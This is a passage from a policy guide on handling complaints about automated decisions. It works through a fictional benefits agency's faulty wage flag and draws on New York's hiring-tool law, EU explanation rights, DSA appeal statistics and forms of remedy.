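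Anonymity makes it easier to make false accusations or report the same problem repeatedly. These are good reasons to investigate an anonymous complaint before acting on it, but not to refuse to read it.

### Complaining together and through representatives

Some faults become visible only when someone compares several cases. Suppose eight claimants who are paid every four weeks visit the same advice centre. The adviser may notice the error before any reviewer at the agency does. She can make one complaint for all eight, so that none of them has to understand the system or deal with the agency alone. She can also ask the agency to look for others in the same position.

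A collective complaint can also hide the fact that some people in the group need a decision sooner than others. If one of the eight faces eviction on Friday while the others have savings, she should be able to appeal separately without leaving the group's complaint.

Representatives matter most when people have no way of knowing that a system has affected them. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) includes HessenDATA, a data-analysis system based on Palantir software and used by police in the German state of Hesse. Someone whose name merely appears in a police analysis would probably never find out, and so would not complain. Civil society groups challenged the system, and the state amended its law in late 2023. The Society for Civil Rights (GFF) filed another complaint in 2024 because it considered the changes inadequate.

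A single driver who loses access to an app usually cannot tell whether the company treated others the same way. Unions can bring together workers who do not share a workplace. The drivers who won their case against Uber in Amsterdam had the support of a drivers' union and Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps workers obtain their data.

The invented agency should get a claimant's written permission before discussing her file with a representative, but it does not need anyone's permission to hear about a general fault. It should also check whom the representatives leave out, because a union may mainly represent its members, and an advice centre may have no staff who speak a small community's language.

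### Protecting complainants from retaliation

People who depend on an organisation every month may fear complaining even if it has never punished anyone. A claimant may worry that her caseworker will examine her next claim more closely. A warehouse worker could lose shifts, and a landlord could refuse to renew a tenant's lease.

The organisation has to remove opportunities to retaliate against people who complain, as well as promise in writing not to do so. The invented agency could store complaints separately from claims and make sure that its system never uses them as a reason for a flag. If a caseworker wanted to open a new investigation into someone with an unresolved complaint, a senior colleague outside the team would have to approve it. The claimant should have a named person to contact if she thinks she is being punished for complaining.

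The agency can also look for retaliation in its own figures. Suppose 5 per cent of comparable claimants who did not complain face a new investigation within a year. About four of the 77 complainants should then face one. If eight or more do, the agency should examine their files, because chance alone would produce that result only about one time in 25. The agency has to compare complainants with similar claimants, because a person whose four-weekly wages caused one wrong flag will probably be wrongly flagged again, whether or not they complain, unless the provider corrects the rule.

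### Reports from staff

Employees often learn about a problem before the people it harms do. A reviewer at the invented agency might see a colleague confirm forty flags in ten minutes on a manager's orders. The reviewer needs a channel to report this that bypasses the manager, and legal protection if the manager finds out.

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws that they learned about through their work, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true. It covers contractors, job applicants and former employees as well as current staff. Employers may not dismiss or demote them for reporting, and in court the employer must prove that it had another reason. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Staff may also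 report directly to an authority. The directive does not protect claimants who complain about their own cases, because they did not learn about the problem through work.

Since 2 August 2026, the directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. This gives the reviewer limited protection for now, because the Act's high-risk duties have not started and an employer cannot yet breach them. She would be better protected if she reported a breach of data protection law, which the directive covered before that date.

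The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, opened a whistleblower tool in November 2025. People can report anonymously in any official EU language, then use a secure inbox to answer questions and track their report. The tool is better suited to someone who works for a developer of large models than to the invented agency's reviewer, who would normally need to go to a national authority.

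Encryption cannot prevent an employer from using the details in a report to guess who wrote it. If only three people attended a meeting described in the report, the manager has three suspects. Staff should therefore get independent advice before they report, especially about which details could identify them.

Some people speak publicly instead. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, had already resigned when he told New York's City Council in October 2026 that the industry's approach was "extremely reckless", as reported in The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). The directive protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances, such as when an authority has failed to act on a report or the public faces imminent danger, so an employee who goes to the press first takes a greater risk.

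### How New York's hiring law produced two complaints

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, regulates automated tools that help employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for racial and gender bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can impose penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

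Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. It applies only if they rely solely on the tool's output, give that output more weight than any other criterion or let it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties. An applicant cannot see how much weight her score carried, so she cannot check an employer's claim that it is exempt.

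For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices. Many students could not find the documents in the time allowed, although they clicked through an average of 17 pages when looking for a notice and 19 when looking for an audit report.

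The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have emailed notices to applicants, which the students would have missed because they did not apply for jobs. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers call this situation "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell whether the rest are exempt or breaking the law.

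The published audits were also suspiciously favourable. Under a common American rule of thumb, it is a warning sign if one group's selection rate is less than 80 per cent of the most successful group's rate. Only nine of 386 published ratios were below 80 per cent. In a related study, auditors reported that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers may have feared that a bad result would help someone sue them for discrimination.

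A longer search, reported in *Auditing the Audits* by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, had similar results. After hundreds of hours of work, the researchers had found 116 audits in 44 reports by November 2024. The audits covered about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98 per cent of those companies used applicant-tracking software, much of it with automated features. The city kept no central collection of audits, and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

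Applicants who did suspect a violation had to find the right office. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the agency's complaint page, lets people report a missing audit, summary or notice online without creating an account. But the page is for reporting employers that "used an AEDT", and rejected applicants seldom know whether one was used. DCWP directs claims of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights, so a woman who thinks a biased tool rejected her without notice may need to complain to both agencies.

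In June 2025, Vilda Vera Mayuga, then DCWP's commissioner, told the City Council that the agency had not received a significant number of complaints under Local Law 144 (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She also said that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, reports a total of two complaints in two years.

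The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025 as report 2024-N-6. Auditors called 311, the city's general help line, with test complaints about hiring tools. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 per cent of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that help-line staff told one caller to complain to the employer she was reporting. Staff did not record most of the calls as complaints about hiring tools, so an agency searching its own records would have found too few.

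According to the vendor's post, three of the 12 test calls reached the right place. With so few calls, the true failure rate could be anywhere from just under half to more than nine in ten. Even the lower rate would be unacceptable for a law enforced mainly through complaints.

The auditors also repeated DCWP's review of 32 companies' published audits. DCWP had found one problem. The auditors found at least 17 potential violations, such as problems with the independence of the companies' auditors, the data and the way companies published the results. They did not prove these violations. Because the sample included only companies that had published audits, it could not reveal those that had ignored the law altogether.

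DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is weak reassurance, because the agency received almost no complaints, lost most of the test calls and missed most of the problems the auditors identified. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations fully and one partly, including those for clearer instructions and better tracking of complaints. Citing limited resources, it declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints.

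Sources differ on whether the agency could have done more. *Null Compliance* says the law gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively, whereas Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement but the agency rarely uses it. DCWP could at least read audits on public websites without any special power, as it had already done for the 32 companies.

The current commissioner, Samuel Levine, took over after that reply, in early 2026. He previously led consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. The city has since given the agency more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and algorithmic decisions are among its priorities, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). *The Chief* reports that Levine wants to enforce existing laws. A better complaint form cannot help applicants who will never learn that a tool rejected them,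 but more investigators could.

The law may have had some effect that complaint figures do not capture. One employer told the *Null Compliance* researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Other cities would still do well to change the law's design. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a summary of the study, reports two of the researchers' proposals, which are to cover any software that ranks applicants, however much weight an employer gives it, and to collect the audits in a central database. Applicants could then look up an employer's audit, and inspectors could see which employers had not filed one.

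### Testing a channel against Guiding Principle 31

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, adopted in 2011, include eight criteria for complaint procedures outside the courts. They appear in Principle 31. The first seven apply to both public and private procedures, and the eighth is for those that a company runs or takes part in, though a public agency can use it too. The criteria are broad, so an organisation has to decide what would count as evidence for each. The invented agency might use these signs:

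| Criterion | Meaning | What an outsider could check at the invented agency |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People trust the channel, and someone answers for its fairness | The complaints team does not report to the head of claims review, and advice centres send clients to it |
| Accessible | Its intended users know about it and get help | Most people in a random sample of stopped claimants can explain how to complain |
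| Predictable | The steps, time limits and possible outcomes are clear | Every letter gives a date for the reply, and the log shows how often the agency met it |
| Equitable | Complainants have the information and advice they need | The claimant receives the reasons for the flag and the number of a free adviser before she has to argue her case |
| Transparent | Complainants hear about progress, and the public can see results | The agency publishes complaint numbers, response times and outcomes every year |
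| Rights-compatible | Outcomes respect human rights | Nobody has to give up the right to go to court in return for an answer |
| A source of continuous learning | The organisation uses complaints to prevent further harm | The risk register contains a change that began with a complaint |
| Based on engagement and dialogue | Users help to design and review the channel | Claimants can point to a change they asked for, or to a written reason for rejecting it |

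An average score would be misleading here, because a procedure that is fair, quick and open to the public does not help a claimant who has never heard of it. In New York, the complaint channel failed on accessibility because calls were misdirected, and on learning because the agency refused to find out why people do not complain. An easy online form could not make up for either failure.

The best way to test the early steps is to copy the Comptroller's auditors. The invented agency could have people submit 40 test complaints over a month, ten each by telephone, post, website and office counter. Some of these people should speak little of the official language, and most of the complaints should not mention AI. The agency would record how many complaints reached the right team, how many of them staff linked to the AI system, and how many received an answer by the promised date. It should trace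 every failure, because ten complaints per route are too few to give a precise success rate.

Test complainants already know the channel exists and have nothing to fear, so they cannot show why real claimants stay silent. To find out, the agency has to contact a random sample of people whose payments it stopped and ask whether they understood the letter, whether they knew they could complain and what put them off. An advice centre would probably get franker answers than the agency.

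If the improvements work, complaints will rise. Suppose the share of claimants who complain when their payments are wrongly stopped increased from 5 to 20 per cent. The invented agency would receive 200 justified complaints a year instead of 50, even though it made no more errors. A manager whose bonus depended on reducing complaints would then have an incentive to undo the improvements.

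## Evaluating a complaint about an AI system

On 8 April, a claimant phones the fictional benefits agency. The agency stopped her payments on 1 April because its system found two wage payments in March. She says the system counted her wages twice. She has missed two weekly payments of 300 euros, has no savings and must pay her rent on 15 April. The agency handles her complaint in eight steps.

| Date | Step | What the invented agency does |
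|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Acknowledge | Reads the complaint back to her and promises a decision by 22 April |
| 8 April | Sort | Marks the complaint urgent because of the rent |
| 9 April | Suspend the effect | Pays the missing 600 euros and resumes weekly payments for now |
| 9 April | Preserve the evidence | Saves the log, the wage data and the software version |
| 10–13 April | Reconstruct the decision | Has someone new to the case repeat the calculation |
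| 14 April | Hear the claimant | Phones her and asks for payslips |
| 15 April | Decide | Finds that the flag was wrong |
| 16 April | Give reasons | Explains the decision and tells her where she can take it next |

### Three questions in one complaint

Whoever handles the complaint has to find out whether the system's output was wrong, whether the agency broke the law in reaching its decision, and whether the same fault affects other people. The answer can be yes to one of these questions and no to another, as three cases at the invented agency show.

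| Case | Was the output wrong? | Was the process unlawful? | Does it affect others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system counted two four-weekly wages as one month's income, and the reviewer read the file | Yes | Not necessarily | Probably everyone paid every four weeks |
| The claimant had hidden a second job, but the reviewer confirmed the flag without opening the file | No | Possibly, because the decision was in effect automated | Yes, if the reviewer treated other files the same way |
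| A clerk typed one wage incorrectly | Yes | Not necessarily | Probably not |

Staff can easily miss the problem in the second case. They may reject the claimant's complaint and close the file because she was not entitled to the money. But a reviewer who confirms a correct flag without reading it will also confirm wrong ones. The handler should therefore write down an answer to each question and pass any sign of a wider fault to the data analyst who monitors the system's totals.

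### Sorting complaints by urgency and severity

An acknowledgement should give the claimant a reference number, a named contact and a deadline for the decision. Staff should also ask what she cannot pay for this week, because people explaining their wages do not always mention an eviction notice.

The invented agency could sort complaints into three classes:

| Class | Example | First action |
|---|---|---|
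| Urgent | She may lose her home or go without food or medicine within days | Decide by the next working day whether to resume payment |
| Serious | She has lost income but can manage for a month | Decide within three working days whether to resume payment |
| Ordinary | A letter names the wrong employer, but her payments continue | Correct the record by the normal deadline |

A complaint's class depends on how much harm the decision will do if the complaint is right, and how soon that harm becomes hard to reverse. Staff should not sort complaints by how well they are written or by their chance of success, since nobody has investigated them yet. An ordinary complaint also becomes more serious if ten people make it in the same week.

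### Suspending the decision and preserving the evidence

Suspending a decision during a review costs money when the decision was right. On the assumptions made earlier, 77 households would complain if the invented agency kept stopping payments for a year, 50 of them with good reason. If each complaint took two weeks to review and the agency paid all of them in the meantime, it would pay 30,000 euros to the 50 households entitled to the money and 16,200 euros to the other 27.

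More people might complain if doing so kept their payments going. If all 2,700 claimants whose payments the agency was right to stop complained, two weeks of payments would cost 1.62 million euros, some of which the agency could recover. The agency can limit this cost by deciding complaints quickly. It could also refuse interim payments when the evidence is already strong, for example when the claimant has admitted to an undeclared job, provided a named senior official signs the refusal.

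The handler should save the evidence on the day the complaint arrives, because routine deletion or a software update can destroy it. This evidence includes the log entry, the software version and its settings, the wage data as they stood when the system flagged the claim, the reviewer's notes and the letter to the claimant. If the provider has since corrected the rule, the new version will not flag the claim when staff rerun it, and they may wrongly conclude that the system never made the mistake.

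### Reconstructing the decision and hearing the claimant

The handler should not be the reviewer who confirmed the flag, the reviewer's manager or anyone who reports to either of them. The handler should look at the wage entries before reading the reviewer's conclusion, so that it does not influence her.

At the invented agency, the log shows that the system added two wage payments of 900 euros, dated 2 March and 30 March, and compared the total of 1,800 euros with an income limit of 1,400 euros. The reviewer spent six minutes on the file, which contained no payslips. The handler repeats the calculation with a single payment and finds that the system would not have raised a flag.

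The handler still does not know whether the second payment was an ordinary wage, a bonus or pay from another job, so she explains to the claimant by phone what she has found and asks about the two dates. The claimant sends photographs of payslips that each cover four weeks. Thirteen payments of 900 euros come to 11,700 euros a year, or 975 euros a month, well below the limit.

A phone call is enough here because the payslips settle the matter. If the decision depended on whether the agency believed the claimant, she should be able to speak to the decision-maker in person, with an adviser or interpreter if she wants one. Before the decision, she should also see any evidence against her, such as a letter from an employer, because she may be able to show that it concerns someone else with the same name.

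### Who has to prove what

The claimant should have to supply only the documents she can reasonably get, such as payslips, because the agency and its provider hold most of the evidence. The agency must then show that its decision was right. If it cannot produce the evidence by the deadline, it must decide in her favour.

Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between social media users and platforms, applies a similar rule. It asks the platform for the disputed post or other material, and if the platform doesn't supply it within 30 days, the centre may decide for the user by default. According to its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026), 72 per cent of its decisions that year were default decisions. Users had sent in more than 5,000 eligible complaints about suspended accounts, but by the end of the period the centre had received the material and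 made a decision in fewer than 150.

Many users were frustrated because default decisions are not binding on the platform and are made without examining whether it was right. The rule would work better inside the invented agency, where the director can order staff to pay. A dishonest claimant might occasionally win because the agency had lost a log. The agency could still open a new investigation with fresh evidence, but it could not withhold her money based on evidence it was unable to produce.

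### A decision with reasons

The claimant needs to be able to tell from the decision whether the agency understood her complaint. The invented agency writes:

> We were wrong to stop your payment. Our system added your wages of 2 March and 30 March and treated the total, 1,800 euros, as your income for one month. Your payslips show that your employer pays you every four weeks, so your monthly income is 975 euros, which is below the limit of 1,400 euros. If your employer had paid you only once in March, the system would not have marked your claim. The member of staff who checked your claim did not have your payslips. We are now looking for other people affected by the same mistake. If you disagree with any part of this decision, you can ask the ombudsman to review it free of charge. The address and the deadline are below.

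Reasons matter even more when the agency rejects a complaint. In its letter, the agency should answer the claimant's argument, identify the evidence that counted against her and explain what further evidence could change the result. She can use the letter to decide whether to take the complaint further, and an adviser can quickly see where the agency may have gone wrong.

### The legal right to an explanation

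Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people can ask an organisation for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision that significantly affects them. The organisation must normally answer within a month. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on how much organisations have to reveal.

The case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract for 10 euros a month. The company relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). A court ordered the agency to explain how it had profiled her. According to Inventa's *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring*, the agency gave only a limited explanation and invoked trade secrecy, and the City of Vienna then had to enforce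 the order.

According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. It doesn't have to disclose the algorithm, and a complicated formula would not be enough. The court suggested that a company could explain how different personal data would have changed the result. The invented agency does this in its sentence about a single wage payment in March.

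A company that claims a trade secret must disclose the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see, as the law firm Arthur Cox (2025) explains. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access to information that involves trade secrets. Review by the authority or court stops the company from deciding alone what to keep secret, but it can be slow, and the person may never see the material.

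Article 86 of the AI Act adds another right to an explanation, which also covers decisions made by people.

| | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Decisions based on the output of most listed high-risk systems, if they have such effects and the person considers them harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights |
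| Who must explain | The organisation responsible for the personal data | The deployer |
| What the person receives | Meaningful information about the logic | A clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

The hypothetical agency might avoid Article 15 by arguing that its reviewer made the decision, but that argument would not help it under Article 86. This newer right applies only where other EU law does not already provide that right, and legislators can make exceptions. It also covers only high-risk systems, so claimants probably cannot make much use of it until the rules for listed uses take effect in December 2027.

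Neither right obliges the agency to change a wrong decision. A claimant can receive a full explanation of how the system doubled her income figure and still have to appeal to get her money back.

### When the provider holds the evidence

A deployer may be unable to explain a decision because the provider has the evidence. According to Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, company software often logs an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, instructions, retrieved documents or thresholds that shaped the result. Providers also update or replace the models they host, so without a record of versions and changes, it may be impossible to tell which configuration produced the disputed result.

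At the invented agency, the log might say only "income too high", while the provider alone knows that its rule adds up wages by calendar month. The agency should therefore have the contract include:

- a log for every flag with the version, settings, input data and specific reasons
- advance notice of changes and a dated list of past ones
- a way to rerun an old case for as long as a claimant can still appeal
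- answers to questions about a disputed case within, say, three working days
- permission to explain the decision to the claimant and to show confidential material to a regulator or court
- the same help after the contract ends.

The agency has the most influence before it signs the contract. It could ask each bidder to reconstruct one past decision, which would reveal more than a promise of "full auditability". A small deployer that buys a standard product may be unable to negotiate these terms. If the provider will not keep old versions, the deployer should at least save the inputs, instructions, settings and outputs. If it still can't explain a decision, the missing evidence should count against the deployer, because the deployer, not the affected person, chose the supplier.

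### How online platforms handle complaints

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has produced far more data on complaints than any benefits system. Platforms use AI and human moderators to remove posts, suspend accounts and handle user reports. Article 20 of the DSA gives users at least six months to challenge such a decision free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise complaint handling, and the platform may not decide complaints by automated means alone.

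Under Article 21, users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) explain in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* that there are eleven of these bodies, all free to users, and that the platforms pay whether they win or lose. Platforms must cooperate in good faith but do not have to follow the bodies' decisions.

In the first two years of the Digital Services Act, users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms themselves, which reversed 30 per cent of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026). *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog analysis of the platforms' own reports, found that in the second half of 2025 the largest platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1 per cent of the 45.3 million complaints for which they disclosed an outcome. Users took only 14,989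 disputes to outside bodies in those six months, about one for every 3,000 complaints decided internally.

Appeals to outside bodies are increasing. Appeals Centre Europe alone received 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). When it could review the content, it overturned the platform's decision 74 per cent of the time. It asked Google for more than 850 pieces of content and received two.

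Complainants who win a dispute often see no change. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, gives the best figures on compliance, which come from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin where both lead writers work. In 2025, 64.9 per cent of its cases ended in line with its view, including nearly 90 per cent at TikTok and about 13 per cent at Meta's platforms. These rates include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, which therefore had nothing to change. Complainants got what they wanted in 69 per cent of cases at TikTok, 53 per cent at LinkedIn and fewer than 7 per cent at Meta.

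User Rights also invites platforms to reconsider their decisions at the start of a case, and 35.8 per cent of its completed cases ended with the platform correcting its decision at that stage. The invented agency could also correct obvious mistakes early. It should still record the cause of each mistake, or quick corrections would hide a fault that affects hundreds of other claimants.

The fee rules affect how much an organisation learns from losing. In a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec, platforms made more accurate decisions when users could appeal to an outside body whose decisions were binding. Users paid a fee to appeal, and the platform refunded it and paid the body only if the user won. Sullivan and colleagues argue that the current system, which is free for users, encourages quantity over quality. They run a working group for platforms, which pay the fees in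 that system, but their point about incentives is sound, because a platform that pays the same fee whether it wins or loses saves no money on a case when its decision was right. Charging a fee for benefits appeals would be a mistake, since it would deter people whose income has just stopped. The agency could instead charge the cost of each successful appeal to the department that made the decision.

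Platforms' internal complaint handling may also be poor. According to the accounting firm KPMG, auditors gave more negative opinions on content moderation duties than on any others in 2024/2025, and complaint handling was among the worst areas. The campaign group HateAid (2025) tested the reporting and complaint routes over 15 months and found serious deficiencies. On 30 November 2026 the EU made Meta's promises to improve both routes on Facebook and Instagram legally binding, and Meta has four months to carry them out, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

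An external study for the Commission found that the out-of-court dispute system is operational but depends on clearer law, better technical links and good-faith cooperation (summarised in the European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*). An evaluation of the Digital Services Act (DSA), which opened for public comment on 4 December, covers both routes (The Brussels Times, *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes*, 2026).

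### What a reversal rate can and cannot show

The reversal rate is the share of complaints that end with a changed decision. In the second half of 2025, it varied greatly among the platforms covered in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*.

| Service | Complaints decided | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| SHEIN | 514,510 | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 427,067 | 67.1% |
| TikTok | 15,411,338 | 46.2% |
| Snapchat | 130,767 | 11.8% |
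| YouTube | 7,012,932 | 9.6% |

YouTube's rate could be low because it makes fewer mistakes, receives more hopeless complaints or is less willing to admit an error. SHEIN's rate could be high because its first decisions are careless, or because sellers supply a missing document and get their products back. The figures don't show which explanation is right, and they exclude wrong decisions that nobody challenged.

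The way an appeals body counts its cases can change the share that users win as much as the quality of the decisions does. In the year to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe overturned 1,714 of the 2,907 decisions it could review, or 59 per cent. Users won 88 per cent of cases if its 7,378 default decisions are included. The platforms' reports for late 2025 show users winning 85.5 per cent of disputes at outside bodies, and default decisions probably account for much of that figure too.

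The overturn rate can also rise because the mix of complaints changes. Appeals Centre Europe's rate rose from 59 to 74 per cent between its two latest reports, whose periods overlap by six months. Fraud and scams were the most common subject of eligible disputes between April and September 2026. The centre had already been overturning 80 per cent of platforms' decisions to leave up suspected scams, so its overall rate could have risen without platforms getting worse at moderation.

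The underlying data are also poor. Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints but no outcomes. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined reports by the eight largest social media platforms for the same six months and found problems with consistency and completeness at all eight.

Reversal rates still have some uses. Platforms changed 17.7 million of their own decisions in half a year, which is a strong argument for letting people complain. Within one organisation, a sudden change in the rate is worth investigating if the kinds of complaint and the counting rules have stayed the same. The invented agency could also have an outsider re-examine a random sample of rejected complaints, because a low reversal rate may only mean that handlers defend their colleagues.

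### Using AI to sort or answer complaints

AI is already increasing the number of complaints. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, handled 3,490 in 2025, 54 per cent more than the year before. This was partly because AI tools now suggest the Ombudsman to people looking for help, according to Agence Europe's *Complaints to European Ombudsman jump by 54% in 2025*. AI can also help people write complaints, so staff will see more polished letters, some with irrelevant legal arguments. They should judge the facts and not take fluent writing as evidence that a complaint is strong or dishonest.

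An organisation can use AI to translate complaints, identify missing information and group complaints about the same fault. Grouping is probably the most valuable use, because "paid every four weeks", "two wages in March" and "my income doubled" may all refer to one mistake. A person can read all 77 complaints that the invented agency receives in a year. This would be difficult for a platform with millions of complaints, since spending two minutes on each of the 45.3 million complaints would take about 1.5 million hours.

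The risk of using AI to sort complaints is that an urgent one ends up at the bottom of the queue. A cautious rule would let the AI move complaints up the queue but never down, and let only a person reject or close them. The organisation should test the AI with planted complaints, including short, poorly spelled ones that mention an eviction only in passing.

A language model used to draft replies to complaints can give convincing reasons for a decision even if the decision is wrong or was made for other reasons. The handler should therefore decide the complaint and record her own reasons first, and use AI only to clarify or translate them. She should not use the system that produced the disputed output to assess the complaint, because it is likely to repeat any mistake it made.

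Automation carries less risk when it can only help the claimant. The hypothetical agency could let software resume payments as soon as someone complains, but require a person to decide whether to stop them again. Platforms cannot apply this rule to every dispute, because automatically restoring a threatening post could harm the person it targets.

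## Putting things right for people and correcting the system

The invented benefits agency has admitted that it was wrong to stop the claimant's payment, and she has her 600 euros back. It still has to deal with any other harm the mistake caused her and correct its system, which will otherwise make the same mistake the next time someone receives two wages in one month.

### Five forms of remedy

A remedy is what an organisation does to put things right for a person who has been wronged. Under the OECD's guidance, companies responsible for a harm should try to put people in the position they would be in if the harm had not happened. The guidance lists five forms of remedy, and most serious cases need several.

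*Restitution* gives back what the person lost. A social media platform does this when it restores an account that its software suspended by mistake. The invented agency did it by paying for the two missed weeks and resuming payments.

*Compensation* covers losses that remain after restitution. Australia's government will pay 475 million Australian dollars to people harmed by Robodebt, an automated scheme that claimed debts from benefit recipients. This is on top of refunds and cancelled debts, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. If the invented agency's claimant paid 35 euros in bank charges because her account was empty, the agency owes her that as well.

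*Rehabilitation* means medical or psychological care, or legal and social services. After the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, municipalities offered the wronged parents help with housing, debts and health. A household that fell behind on rent because the agency in the example stopped its income may need a debt adviser more urgently than a letter of regret.

*Satisfaction* includes acknowledging the facts, apologising and punishing those responsible. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 825 million euros for using automated systems to suspend drivers without sufficient human oversight, according to the OECD's *Uber Fined €825 Million for Automated Driver Account Suspensions Without Due Process*. A fine goes to the state, so a driver who lost a month's earnings would still need compensation.

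*Guarantees of non-repetition* are changes that help to prevent the same harm in future, such as adopting a new policy or abandoning the system. Abandoning the system, as Amsterdam did with Smart Check, is the strongest measure an organisation can take.

### Finding the cause

The complaint handler at the invented agency found that the system had added together the wages of 2 and 30 March. This explains one flag, but to protect other people, the agency has to keep investigating why the system did this.

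| What went wrong at the invented agency | What would correct it |
|---|---|
| The system doubled one claimant's income | Correct her record |
| Its rule adds up wages by calendar month | Have the provider convert four-weekly wages into a monthly figure |
| Nobody tested the rule on people paid every four weeks | Add such cases to the tests for every new version |
| The reviewer had no payslips | Request payslips before a reviewer decides |

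The first correction alone would help one person. The last correction could help people whose flags are wrong for different reasons, because a payslip also shows when a wage was mistyped or a job ended in February.

The agency should check that it has found the real cause. Its data analyst can ask the provider to rerun the old case on a copy of the software with only the wage rule changed. If the flag disappears, the rule was responsible.

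### Looking for others harmed in the same way

In one year of stopped payments, the invented agency would have upheld 50 complaints and never heard from another 950 households it had wronged. It could estimate how many there were only by checking cases at random.

Suppose the agency draws 200 of the year's 3,700 stopped payments and gives them to caseworkers who had no part in the original decisions. At 30 minutes per case, the check would take 100 hours. The caseworkers would find about 54 wrong decisions, or 27 per cent. Allowing for chance, the true error rate is probably between 21 and 33 per cent, so the agency probably wronged between about 780 and 1,220 households.

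Even the lower figure justifies reopening all 3,700 decisions. The review would take about 1,850 hours, which is a year's work for one and a half reviewers and less than two hours for each wronged household it found. If each of the 950 silent households lost at least the 1,800 euros the agency estimated, the agency owes them at least 1.71 million euros. If the sample had contained only two errors, a full review would take about 50 hours per wronged household. The agency might then do better to search for cases like those two and invite everyone else to ask for a review.

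A search for the known fault is much quicker, because the agency could within a day list everyone who is paid every four weeks. But suppose that fault explains only 30 of the 54 errors. The other 24 would represent about 440 households over the year, and the search would miss all of them. It makes sense to run the search first, so that some people get their money within days, and then carry on with the full review.

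The invented agency's caseworkers need to see payslips this time rather than simply repeat the original check, because the agency's reviewers missed half of the planted wrong flags. If a claimant doesn't reply to a request for payslips, caseworkers should telephone her or ask her employer, and not treat her silence as proof that the agency was right. Someone who didn't complain about losing her income may well not answer a letter about it either. For the same reason, the agency should repay people without making them apply.

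### When to pause or withdraw a system

While the agency investigates, the system could go on harming people. Four questions help to decide whether to pause it.

| Question | Reason to pause | Answer at the invented agency |
|---|---|---|
| What would another week of errors do? | The harm is grave or hard to reverse | About 19 more households would wrongly lose their income |
| Does anyone know the cause and whom it affects? | The fault could be wider than it looks | Only partly, with 24 of the 54 errors unexplained |
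| Does something else catch the errors? | No safeguard has passed a test | Reviewers catch only half |
| What would happen without the system? | A pause would do less harm | About 52 irregular claims a week would stay in payment |

At 300 euros each, those 52 claims would cost the invented agency about 15,600 euros in the first week, and the total would grow each week. The agency should pause because it could recover some of that money later, while a household cannot recover a lost home. The answer could be different in a hospital, where switching off software that puts urgent scans first might make seriously ill patients wait longer.

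A pause can cover only part of the system. If every error in the sample had come from the wage rule, the agency could switch off that rule and keep the others. It could also let the system keep producing flags without stopping anyone's payment, as its risk register requires after a failed test.

Before pausing the system, the agency should write down what would allow a restart. Requiring that reviewers confirm fewer than 25 per cent of the wrong flags in a new test is better than setting a date, because the date will arrive whether or not anyone has fixed the fault.

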